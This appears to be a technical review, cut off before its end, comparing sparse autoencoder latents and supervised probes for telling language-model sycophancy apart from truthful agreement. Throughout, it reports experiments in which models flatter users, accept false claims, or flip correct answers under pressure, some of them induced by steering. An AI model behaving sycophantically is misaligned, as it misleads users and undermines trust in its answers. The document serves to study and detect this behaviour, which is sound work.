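# Sparse autoencoder features versus supervised probes for separating sycophancy from truthfulness

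## What has to be told apart, and the two kinds of tool

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to side with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Typically, a user mentions a mistaken belief while asking a question, and the model repeats it, even though it answers the same question correctly when the user suggests no answer. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe sycophancy as a documented product of preference-based training, in which developers tune a model towards replies that people rate highly.

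Users are often right, and a model does nothing wrong by confirming a correct claim. But a sycophantic model can use the same words to agree with a false one. Readers can tell the two apart from a transcript only if they already know the answer, and people who know the answer seldom need to ask. This is why researchers are interested in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply.

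A supervised probe is a small classifier that a researcher fits to a language model's activations on labelled examples, with sycophantic replies in one class and other replies in the second. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct the activations from a few features chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope that some of these features will match concepts people recognise. Which tool works better depends a good deal on what it is asked to separate.

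### Four cells, and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses one data set of arithmetic problems and eight of simple factual statements, such as which country a city is in. In its worked example, a user writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and asks what the model believes. If the model answers 5, it has repeated a false claim. If the user had written 6 and the model had answered 6, it would have repeated a true claim, in a sentence that differs by one digit. Whether the model agrees with the user and whether its answer is correct are separate questions, and crossing them gives a two-by-two grid.

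| | Answer correct | Answer incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with user | Genuine agreement (user 6, model 6) | Sycophantic agreement (user 5, model 5) |
| Model disagrees with user | Correct disagreement (user 5, model 6) | Incorrect disagreement (user 6, model 5) |

Incorrect disagreement is the only cell that can separate agreeing with a falsehood from merely stating one. It is easy to forget because a model that can do subtraction rarely contradicts a user who is right.

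A model can agree with a false claim without being sycophantic. If it gets 18 − 12 wrong on its own, its agreement with a user who makes the same mistake isn't evidence of deference. Vennemeyer and colleagues keep an item only if the model passes two tests on a neutral version of the question. The log-probability of the right answer must exceed that of the most likely wrong answer by at least 1, which makes the right answer at least about 2.7 times as likely, and the right answer must appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies. They present this as a working filter, not a theory of knowledge. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) adds a requirement for multiple-choice questions that the model still be right after the answer options swap places. Its sycophancy rate is the share of the remaining questions on which at least one stated wrong opinion flips the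 answer.

How useful such a filter is depends on its details. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, give the same reason for wanting one, but they apply it only once, with the instruction-tuned version of the smallest model in their study. They expect the larger models to have learned whatever the smallest one has. A pair passes if the smallest model accepts the true statement and rejects the false one. This left 71,708 pairs, about an eighth of those available, whereas random guessing would pass a quarter. One surviving pair concerns the political party of A. Boovaraghamoorthy. The true option is the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam and the false one is the National Socialist German Workers' Party, so a model could choose correctly from the sound of the name.

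Another definition of sycophancy builds the knowledge test into the conversation. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studies cases in which the model first answers correctly, then changes its answer after the user objects. This behaviour differs, at least on the surface, from repeating a claim that was in the prompt from the start, and a detector for one may not work on the other.

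Praise is a third variable, independent of the grid. "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" combines sycophantic agreement with sycophantic praise, but the same compliment can precede a correct answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues vary praise separately and include decoys such as "perfectly adequate", which is phrased like a compliment but isn't one. Praise has no answer key, so they don't try to label any of it as genuine. Instead, they give the user the persona of a mathematics professor, who could not deserve a compliment on a simple subtraction. Their follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), covers the general case, where whether praise is excessive depends on what the model praises, how good the user's contribution is and how able the user would be expected to be. The hard contrast for separating sycophancy from truthfulness is the top row of the grid. Praise matters mainly because a detector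 trained on data in which compliments accompany false agreement will learn to detect compliments.

### Dense probes

A language model splits text into tokens, roughly words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each. That vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something back, in two steps:

h′ = h + Attention(LN(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

LN rescales the vector. Attention brings in information from all earlier tokens, and the MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. In Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, the vector has 3,584 entries. Because of attention, the vector at the end of a reply can carry information about both the user's claim and the reply, which is why many probes read it there.

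A dense probe assigns a weight to every entry of the vector. With logistic regression, the usual choice, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and treats p as the probability that the behaviour is present. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], averaged over examples with label y = 1 or y = 0. A penalty on large weights usually goes with it. The weight vector w is then a direction in activation space, and the score of a new example is how far its activation lies along that direction.

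The difference-in-means direction is simpler still and requires no fitting:

w = (mean of h over examples with the behaviour) − (mean of h over examples without it)

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting and controlling concepts, scores both kinds of direction with a dot product, but the directions can still differ. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why with a hypothetical case. Suppose a model represents truth and an unrelated feature along two directions that are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel interference from the unrelated feature, which helps classification but means the result is no longer the truth direction. The difference in means stays on the truth direction, provided the unrelated feature varies independently of truth. For test data of the same kind as the training data,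 Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version of the difference in means, which multiplies it by the inverse of the covariance matrix and amounts to linear discriminant analysis.

Most of the literature reports detection as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1; Wu and Wei plot 1 − AUROC as an error. AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient because scores from different probes have different scales, but it depends on which negatives are included. Suppose the four cells are equal in size, with sycophantic agreement as the positive class and the other three as the negative class. A detector that responds only to agreement ranks every positive above both kinds of disagreement and ties with genuine agreement. Its AUROC is (1 + 1 + ½) / 3, or 0.83, even though it cannot tell sycophantic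 agreement from genuine agreement.

### Dictionaries learned without labels

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and their equations are the standard starting point. An encoder turns the activation x into a long list of numbers, one for each latent i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

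Here e_i is a learned vector, b_i a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent is either silent or active to some degree. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up directions, one per latent:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

The set of latents and their directions d_i is the dictionary. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

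The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to each latent's activity, with λ setting its strength. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, training could reduce the penalty simply by making activities tiny and directions long. Some later designs enforce sparsity in other ways, for instance by keeping only a fixed number of latents active. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

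No label appears anywhere in that objective. What comes out, though, is a numbered list, and nothing in it marks a latent as the one for sycophancy. Somebody has to find it. Templeton and colleagues mostly did so with prompts chosen to contain a concept, often adding "negative" prompts and discarding latents that were active on those too; for one latent, which responds to insecure code, they fitted a linear classifier to a small labelled data set. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, a study of how far sycophancy depends on the model's having somebody to address, compute for each latent

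Δ_i = (mean of f_i over positive examples) − (mean of f_i over negative examples)

and keep the latents with the largest and smallest values. This is the difference-in-means formula again, in the dictionary's coordinates, with nearly all the entries thrown away. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank latents by the absolute size of the same difference, keep the top 16 or 128, and then fit a logistic regression on those. The result is an SAE probe, and it uses the labels twice.

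Choosing a latent by comparing labelled examples is already a restricted form of supervision. The labels can only guide a choice among latents the autoencoder has learned, whereas a dense probe can use any direction. If those latents are good, the restriction may limit how far misleading labels can skew the result, but the choice still depends on the examples.

Researchers can avoid the labelled comparison by choosing latents from the text descriptions that accompany many public dictionaries, as *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) does to pick out sycophancy-related latents. The choice then relies on the description, and a latent described as "agreeing with the other speaker" might well be active in both cells of the top row.

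### When two things vary together

Everything so far assumes that the examples isolate the behaviour, which is hard to do. Two properties are confounded in a data set when they rise and fall together, so that a detector for one can be mistaken for a detector of the other. In Marks and Tegmark's statements of the form "the city of X is in Y", truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability a large Llama model assigns to the text, so a "truth" probe could be detecting probability instead. When "not" is added to the statements, the correlation is −0.63. Training on both sets together makes these opposite correlations counteract each other.

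Polarity, whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, causes the same trouble. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that at layer 7 of the model it examines, a direction that swaps true and false on negated sentences explains about 38% of the truth-related variance, while a direction that works on both kinds of sentence explains about 10%. By the middle layers, the second direction explains more than the first. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) addresses the problem with a two-by-two design in which every fact appears in four forms, true or false and affirmative or negated. It finds one truth direction among the affirmative sentences and another among the negated ones. Their sum gives general truth, and their difference gives polarity.

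The sycophancy grid is also two-by-two, and a small made-up example shows what it does to a probe. This is an illustration and not a finding about any real model. Let the activation be

h = a·u + c·v

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, a is +1 if the model agrees and −1 if it disagrees, and c is +1 if its answer is correct and −1 if it is not. Sycophantic agreement then sits at u − v, genuine agreement at u + v, correct disagreement at −u + v, and incorrect disagreement at −u − v. The model in this example has an agreement feature and a correctness feature, and no others.

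If the user is always wrong in the training data, which is a natural way to collect sycophancy, only two cells can occur, because a model that agrees is wrong and a model that disagrees is right, provided it can do the sum. The difference in means is (u − v) − (−u + v) = 2u − 2v. This direction mixes agreement and error equally, and more data of this kind cannot separate them. The two missing cells both score zero, halfway between the two classes. The table gives the outcome for this and three other designs.

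| Cells in the training data | Direction for sycophantic agreement | Score: sycophantic agreement | Score: genuine agreement | Score: correct disagreement | Score: incorrect disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User always wrong | 2u − 2v | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Model always agrees | −2v | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| No incorrect disagreement, other three equal | u − 2v | 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| All four cells equal | (4/3)(u − v) | 8/3 | 0 | −8/3 | 0 |

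The top and bottom rows give directions that differ only in length, but the choice of threshold still depends on the data. With all four cells present, a researcher can see that genuine agreement scores 0 and set the threshold above it. If the user is always wrong in the data, the obvious threshold is the midpoint, which is exactly where genuine agreement falls, so a little noise will make the detector flag half of it.

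Unequal features make this worse. Suppose the agreement signal is three times as strong as the correctness signal, so that h = 3a·u + c·v. The user-always-wrong direction becomes 6u − 2v, which scores sycophantic agreement at 20, correct disagreement at −20, and genuine agreement at 16. A detector with its threshold at zero would be perfect on its own test data but would label every agreement with a user who was right as sycophantic. Training on the full grid changes only the threshold for difference-in-means here, but it changes the direction for logistic regression. On separable data, logistic regression tends towards the widest possible margin, as Marks and Tegmark note. For these four points, the widest margin lies along u − 3v, which scores sycophantic agreement at 6 and genuine agreement at 0.

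With all four cells equally filled, the direction for sycophantic agreement against the rest is (4/3)(u − v), and the direction for genuine agreement against the rest is (4/3)(u + v). These directions are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. Without the correctness feature, both become (4/3)u and the cosine is 1. More generally, if agreement has strength s and correctness has strength t, the cosine is (s² − t²) / (s² + t²). Vennemeyer and colleagues report a cosine that falls from about 0.99 in early layers to about 0.07 deeper in the network. A correctness signal that grew from a fourteenth of the agreement signal to nine tenths of it would be enough to produce that fall. The cosine also depends on which cells are included. Dropping incorrect disagreement from the example changes it from 0 to −0.32, with the model unchanged.

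The score along u − v is 2 for sycophantic agreement and 0 or less for everything else, so a threshold at 1 detects sycophantic agreement without error. But this model has no sycophancy feature, only separate features for agreement and correctness, which the probe combines. A high AUROC therefore shows that the model contains the information needed to identify sycophantic agreement in a form a linear score can use. Neither a high AUROC nor a pair of perpendicular directions shows that the model itself computes whether it is giving way to the user.

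Suppose, in the same example, that the SAE has learned one latent that is active on agreement and another that is active on error. If the user is always wrong, Δ_i is the same for both, so the labelled comparison cannot distinguish them. On the full grid, each latent alone reaches an AUROC of 0.83, while an SAE probe on the pair classifies every case correctly. Experiments are needed to show whether real dictionaries have two separate latents like these, have a latent for the combination, or miss the distinction.

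Experiments suggest that confounding hurts both tools in practice. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known sentiment, subject, tense and voice, then made two of the properties, such as positive sentiment and a scientific subject, co-occur increasingly often in training. Probes kept their quality up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined, though they still outperformed the SAEs up to 0.9. Mueller and colleagues point out that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that even a couple of examples that break the pattern make separation possible in theory. A good test score on similar data would not reveal the problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that linear concept classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only happen to accompany the concept.

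Models, like probes, can confuse agreement with correctness. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's answer is always right and the model confirms it. The model learns to confirm wrong answers too, because nothing in its training distinguished confirming correct answers from confirming any answer.

Recent sycophancy data sets close some of these gaps but not all. Wu and Wei fix the assistant's reply word for word ("Yes, that's right.") and vary only whether the user's claim is true, so a probe that detects only agreement can't tell the two cases apart. But this is the "model always agrees" row of the table, so a probe that had learned only that the claim is false would still do perfectly. The data set therefore doesn't support Wu and Wei's conclusion that the probe has to represent agreement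 with a false claim. A probe that detects only false claims might also flag every reply in which the model corrects the user.

Bajwa and Poesio, who train on data from Vennemeyer and colleagues, include genuine agreements as 29% of their negative examples to catch probes that have only learned to detect agreement. They concede that they never measured AUROC on sycophantic against genuine agreement alone, and that their figures may partly reflect replies echoing the user. On this mix, a pure agreement detector would score 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. Their best probe reaches 0.976 on held-out facts of the same kind, so it must be detecting something besides agreement there. On arithmetic, which was not in its training data, it reaches 0.879, which is barely better than a pure agreement detector would do if genuine agreements are about as common in that set. The sycophantic replies are also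 all false and the candid ones all true, so a falsehood detector could score 1. Exposing such a detector would require examples of incorrect disagreement, such as the model insisting on 5 when the user correctly says 6.

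## The case for unsupervised dictionary features

Wu and Wei's data and Bajwa and Poesio's data each leave out part of the grid, and a probe fitted to either can exploit the gap. A sparse autoencoder learns from general text before anyone has decided which behaviour to look for, so a labeller's choices, such as making the user always wrong, cannot shape its latents. This is the main argument for looking for sycophancy among dictionary features.

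Templeton and colleagues also argue that dictionaries take less work per concept than probes. A laboratory trains a dictionary once and gets millions of latents. Finding a relevant one then usually takes one or a few well-chosen prompts, whereas a probe can require a new data set for each concept.

A dictionary can also contain abstractions that nobody thought to label, an advantage that the Scaling Monosemanticity researchers expect to matter more for safety. In one test, they asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. The model's architecture makes that impossible, but it replied as if it had complied. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers forced this latent to twice its normal maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget. They write that they might not have predicted this latent's involvement, in which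 case they would have had no reason to fit a probe for it.

Labels can also rest on a wrong assumption about what the model represents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for features meaning "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here", but the model represented whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A similar mistake with sycophancy would be to label replies true or false when the model represents whether they match the user's view.

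People can also inspect a latent by reading the texts that activate it most. For four sample latents, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted the proposed description. The texts that activated a latent strongly fitted its description well, but the fit was worse for weaker activations. The researchers also built difference-in-means directions from the few examples they had used to find some of their latents, but they could not interpret any of these directions by reading the texts that scored highest on them.

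Inspection has limits, though. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent is active on text that fits its description. A latent could respond only to flattery and still miss most of it. Strong activity also doesn't mean that a latent matters to the output. On two prompts the researchers analysed closely, the correlation between a latent's activity and the effect of switching it off was only about 0.12.

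Training without labels doesn't remove every confound either, because properties also occur together in ordinary text, and the sparsity penalty can then cause one latent to combine them. Take the hypothetical model from earlier, with one feature for agreement and one for correctness, each either +1 or −1. A dictionary could have separate latents for agreeing, disagreeing, being correct and being incorrect. Two would be active at a time, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary instead had one latent for each of the four combinations, a single latent of strength √2 would reconstruct the activation equally well, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

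Training would favour the second dictionary, which has a latent for sycophantic agreement although the model has no such feature. That latent would be useful for detection but, like a high AUROC, would not show that the model computes whether it is giving in to the user. Real activations also contain far too many features for every combination to get a latent, so whether a combination gets one depends largely on how common it is in the training text. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on general text that included none of the user-and-assistant exchanges used to tune Claude, so examples of an assistant giving in to a user must have been rare.

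### The praise latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known sycophancy latent comes from the same study, which Templeton and colleagues published in May 2024. A preprint version followed in May 2026, but Anthropic has long since replaced the model it studied, so the result is best read as an early demonstration.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* lists three latents related to sycophancy. One is active when somebody claims to share another person's experience, as in "I have braces, too." Another responds to sarcastic compliments, such as telling someone that their brain is so big it sticks out of their ears. The third, labeled sycophantic praise, is most active on what looks like film dialogue, including a toast to the "greatest, and most popular Emperor Nero" and the line "Your wisdom is unquestionable." The sarcasm latent comes from the dictionary of 34 million latents and the praise latent from the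 one of 1 million, so these examples don't show that a single dictionary separates flattery from sarcasm.

To steer with a latent, Templeton and colleagues split the activation at every token into the part the autoencoder rebuilds and the error it leaves. They set the latent to a chosen value in the rebuilt part, add the error back unchanged, and let the model continue. They set the praise latent to five times its highest activity in the training data. In the prompt, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, the model answered that the saying went back to at least the 1800s. With steering, it called the saying "brilliant and insightful" and the user "an unmatched genius".

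The steered reply also accepted the user's false claim to have invented the phrase. Praise and agreement with a falsehood therefore changed together in this single example, and the study did not test them separately. That would have required including users whose claims were true and checking whether the latent makes the model accept false claims when no compliment is involved. The texts offered as evidence of what the latent responds to were also all written by people rather than by Claude. They show that it responds to flattery in text it reads, but not whether it is active when Claude flatters somebody.

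Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the mere existence of latents related to lying and sycophancy, since knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different things. Human writing contains many stories about yes-men, so it would be surprising if a model trained on a great deal of it had no representation of them. They also state that their work doesn't show that any latent is useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

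For seven concepts where steering with a latent worked, Templeton and colleagues compared the latent with a labelled direction. They built each direction as a difference-in-means vector from one or two examples and tuned its strength by hand. In five cases, including sycophancy, only the latent steered the model usefully. In the other two, one of which was agreement, the vector worked about as well. They judged the results by eye, and they note that the labelled method might do as well or better with more examples. The latent also had no clear advantage for agreement, which is closer than praise to the distinction in the top row of the grid.

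### Taking apart a sycophancy vector

A dictionary can also help researchers inspect a direction already fitted with labels. In 2024 researchers tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. They first made a sycophancy vector at layer 20 from the difference between the model's activations on sycophantic and other answers to multiple-choice questions. They then tested the vector on a user message proposing that everyone eat candy for every meal. Without the vector, the model generated an objection. Adding the vector produced agreement and a garbled defence of candy as part of a balanced diet, and making the vector about a fifth stronger produced nonsense.

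The researchers then used gradient pursuit, an algorithm that looks for a few latents whose directions add up to roughly a given vector. When allowed three latents, it chose none that looked like sycophancy. One was most active on answers, some of them incorrect, though the researchers found its meaning fuzzier than "incorrect answers". Another seemed to respond to repeated phrases, and the third responded to multiple-choice text after the answer had already appeared. Steering with all three still made the model say "yes", but without the sycophantic agreement, since it said it agreed that candy for every meal was a bad idea.

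This is fairly good evidence for inspection. The labelled vector seems to have contained a lot of information about the format of the questions, which testing on more multiple-choice questions would not have revealed. But three latents only approximate the vector, and they may have left out the part that made it work. The researchers also tried two generations of Google's Gemma models and found no small set of latents that reproduced the effect of a sycophancy vector.

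The same experiment produced latents that seemed to track truth. The researchers ran the model on questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with each possible answer, and picked the answer on which a given latent was most active. This method gave the correct answer 56.1% of the time with the latent that had seemed to respond to repeated phrases, and it did as well with three others. Phi-3 Mini itself scores 68.8% on the exam, and guessing among four options would give 25%. The write-up also describes the 56.1% as the score for classifying answers as correct or incorrect, for which guessing could give 50% or more. But the researchers compare it with another model's exam score, which fits the four-option reading better.

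So a single latent, found without training a truth classifier, recovered a good part of the model's knowledge. It did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, so it may have been tracking something particular to exam questions. The exam prompts also contained no user opinions, so the experiment did not test whether the latent still distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones when a user argues for a wrong one. It would have to do this to be useful for telling genuine from sycophantic agreement.

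A different problem is that a latent may register social pressure rather than the model giving in to it. An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared plain exam questions with the same questions followed by a statement that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer. The most important latent at layer 18 had an activity of 1.02 with the added statement and 0.096 without it. It was also active on logical and mathematical notation in plain prompts. The experiment grouped prompts by whether they included social pressure, regardless of the model's answer, so the comparison could not distinguish a latent for pressure from one for giving in.

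### Having somebody to please

The most thorough recent study of sycophancy using dictionaries did not begin by labelling sycophancy. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues proposed that models flatter and give in partly because post-training turns text completion into replies addressed to somebody. They call this quality of being addressed to somebody "addressivity", a term from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin. They looked for it in two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using both the base version of each, which only continues text, and the post-trained version, which answers users.

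They searched for latents with three contrasts, each of which keeps the content of the input and changes one cue:

| Contrast | With an addressee | Without, or with a weaker cue |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The chat format the model was trained on | Five other formats |
| Context | "Respond to what the user says" and four similar instructions | "Continue the following text" and four similar instructions |
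| Pronoun | "I think the answer is B" | The same opinion from a friend, cousin or other third party |

The content came from 500 examples from each of four data sets of conversation, trivia and task requests. For the context and pronoun contrasts, Sun and colleagues used a judge model to check that the replies behaved as intended, and dropped those that didn't. For each contrast, they averaged each latent's activity over the reply and kept the latents with the largest and smallest Δ_i. Adding the direction of the latent with the largest Δ_i to the activations should make the model treat its text more as a reply to somebody, and adding the direction of the one with the smallest should do the opposite.

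That procedure gives a pair of latents for every layer with a dictionary. To choose a layer, Sun and colleagues altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write along a latent's direction, then asked it who was being addressed in chat logs with four participants. They kept the layer where this worsened its answers the most. When they repeated the search for the context and pronoun latents with different wordings, the same latents ranked first every time, so the choice of latents does not depend on particular phrases.

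They then steered the models and measured sycophancy in several ways. In one test, the user objects to the model's answer to an exam question, and the score is the share of correct answers that the model changes to incorrect ones. Another test uses posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" (AITA) where other users judged the poster to be in the wrong. Its validation score is the rate at which the model validates the poster's feelings and views, minus the rate for human replies. The table gives the results for the context latents.

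| Model | Answer flips: unsteered | More addressed | Less addressed | AITA validation: unsteered | More addressed | Less addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, post-trained | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, post-trained | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

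Across all latents and measures, 58 of 60 comparisons in post-trained Gemma and 54 of 60 in post-trained Llama moved significantly in the predicted direction. In the base models, none of the 32 comparisons in Gemma and 4 of the 32 in Llama did. Random latents at the same layer and strength had no comparable effect. For instance, post-trained Gemma's validation score averaged 0.47 when random latents replaced the positive context latent. Steering towards less addressivity left general conversation quality nearly unchanged.

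The contrast between base and post-trained models is less clear than these counts suggest. Sun and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each latent to get the largest effect without lowering exam accuracy by more than 5%. For the positive context latent, they chose a strength of 7 in base Gemma and 70 in the post-trained version, which used a different latent from a different dictionary. The post-trained model's accuracy on its first answers also fell from 71.5% to 66.6%, the largest fall in any setting. The largest change in answer flips in the table, from 0.48 to 0.29, was in a base model.

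A second experiment addresses part of this by steering both versions with the same latent, found in the base model. The user states a wrong answer and asks "Am I right?" Steering raised the rate of "Yes" by 36 percentage points in post-trained Gemma and by about 3 in the base version. In Llama it raised the rate by less than half a point in either version, although the post-trained model's internal preference for "Yes" increased. On the Reddit posts, steering shifted both post-trained models more than their base versions. Overall, the results support the claim that post-training strengthens the link, more firmly for Gemma than for Llama.

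Sun and colleagues also looked for a sycophancy latent by comparing cases where the model said "Yes" with those where it said "No". The user in these exam questions is always wrong, so the latent they found could represent agreement, error or the word "Yes". Switching off the addressivity latent reduced this latent's activity by 98% in post-trained Llama but increased it by 11% in post-trained Gemma.

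The answer-flip test counts only correct answers that become incorrect, not incorrect answers that become correct, so a latent that makes the model change any answer after an objection would get the same score as one for sycophancy. The study also includes no cases of genuine agreement. It does show, in several quite different tests, that treating the text as a reply to somebody makes post-trained models more accommodating.

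Sun and colleagues also tested the base Gemma models without using a dictionary. They post-trained the models with "John" in place of "user" as the name of the person addressed. The larger model then flipped 55% of its correct answers for John and 54% for people with other names, so it had learned to accommodate anyone in the conversation.

### How much of the work is unsupervised

All of these studies use labels or labelled contrasts after training the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues could find their sycophancy latent with one or two examples. The Phi-3 researchers started from a vector made with sycophancy labels and used an answer key to find which latents tracked truth. Sun and colleagues used written contrasts, a judge model, an answer key for the chat logs, and a tuning set of 100 examples from the main evaluation data. Only selecting latents by description, as in *Good Arguments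 Against the People Pleasers*, needs no labelled examples.

Labels used only to pick one existing latent from a dictionary of 33,554,432 (2²⁵) contribute at most 25 bits of information, whereas a dense probe on Qwen2.5-7B uses them to set 3,584 weights. Picking a single latent therefore leaves much less room for overfitting, which should help most when there are few examples. It gives little protection against a strong confound, because 25 bits are enough to select a latent that responds to compliments.

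The addressivity study makes better use of the dictionary than the others because its main contrasts are not about sycophancy or truth, so confounds in sycophancy labels could not have affected which addressivity latents it found. But those confounds could not have affected a difference-in-means direction computed from the same contrasts either, and Sun and colleagues did not compare the two methods. Their results support the idea that addressivity matters, but do not show whether a dictionary was needed to discover this.

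Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make a narrower case for SAEs in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. They argue that SAEs are powerful for discovering concepts nobody had in mind, even if less effective for acting on known ones. They think this distinction explains why some studies of SAEs report success and others failure. *Position*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, repeats the argument and includes auditing and safety among the proposed uses.

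Sycophancy is a known concept, so on this view a dictionary would not be the first choice for detecting it. But the confounds in a sycophancy data set are often unknown, and the Phi-3 decomposition suggests that a dictionary can help find them.

Others see this as a retreat. In an online exchange reproduced by the interpretability researcher Sam Marks, one participant whose team had tested SAEs recalled that early hopes were much higher. Dictionaries were supposed to find unknown concepts, represent them crisply and ideally break down a model's activations completely. The participant still considered finding unknown concepts a promising use, but a weaker claim on its own. Marks replied that the probing experiments don't really test how crisply a dictionary represents concepts.

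A more ambitious use of dictionary features is to isolate concepts that people can describe but can't label. For example, people can describe the difference between a model giving the answer it represents as correct and giving the answer the user believes is correct. But they have no labelled examples that separate the two on questions nobody can check. Researchers have handled a similar problem in a classifier that relied on gender to predict people's professions from short biographies. They found latents that responded to gender and switched them off, which corrected the classifier without labelled examples that isolated gender.

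To detect sycophancy, a researcher could fit an SAE probe on data in which the user is always wrong and then remove the latents that respond to agreement or compliments. In the made-up example, this would leave an error detector, which separates sycophantic from genuine agreement perfectly. It would work only if the dictionary had separate latents for agreement and error, and if the researcher could recognise them. Recognising them can be hard. People who read the texts that activated one latent in Phi-3 Mini thought it responded to repeated phrases, but it picked out correct answers.

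## The case for supervised directions

A researcher who can label the cells of the grid can fit a direction to the distinction they care about, without relying on a dictionary to contain the right latents. They put sycophantic agreement in one class and the remaining three cells in the other, then fit a direction that separates the two classes. The direction can also use the whole activation, including whatever a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

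The method also requires few resources, and work on "persona vectors" has automated it. A dictionary requires little work per concept, but that helps little when only one concept matters. Labels for arithmetic and simple facts can come from an answer key, but opinions have none, so nobody can tell which agreement is genuine.

### Separating the two kinds of agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues ran the most direct test, mainly on Qwen3-30B-Instruct. Their arithmetic data set has 8,000 rows, and their eight factual data sets have about 4,000 each. They computed difference-in-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise from the activation at the end of the reply, using only questions that passed the knowledge filter.

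The directions for the two kinds of agreement reached an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15, but exceeded 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. Praise was easy to detect from layer 8 onwards.

These scores compare each behaviour with every example that lacks it, so the negatives for sycophantic agreement include disagreements as well as genuine agreements. For another model, Llama-3.3-70B, Vennemeyer and colleagues report 10,000 sycophantic agreements, 10,000 genuine agreements and 20,000 disagreements, as expected from four equal cells. If the Qwen data have the same proportions, even a direction that ranks every disagreement below every sycophantic agreement needs an AUROC of at least 0.91 on sycophantic against genuine agreement to score 0.97, so the disagreements alone can't explain the result.

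The Llama counts also show that the two kinds of agreement are easier to tell apart in later layers. In layers 5 to 20, the classification separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but sorted the two kinds of agreement correctly only 53% of the time. In layers 65 to 80, it sorted them correctly 93% of the time.

However, the researchers had to script the sycophantic replies in these data and run the model over the text. The knowledge filter leaves only easy questions, and without steering the model almost never accepts a false claim about them. The direction therefore distinguishes scripted replies that repeat a user's mistake from other scripted replies, but it does not show what happens when a model generates a sycophantic reply itself.

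At layer 30 of Llama-3.3-70B, directions from the last token reached an average AUROC of 0.98 across arithmetic and general claims, compared with 0.62 for directions from two tokens earlier. The information seems to become available only once the answer is complete. This is fine for checking finished replies, but it doesn't show that the model represents the difference between sycophancy and truthfulness while generating the answer.

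### Agreement plus correctness

To compare the behaviours, Vennemeyer and colleagues next stacked each behaviour's directions from the nine data sets and found the axis that captures most of what those directions have in common. The cosine similarity between the axes for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 and fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, before rising moderately from layer 30. The praise axis had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement axes in all layers. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

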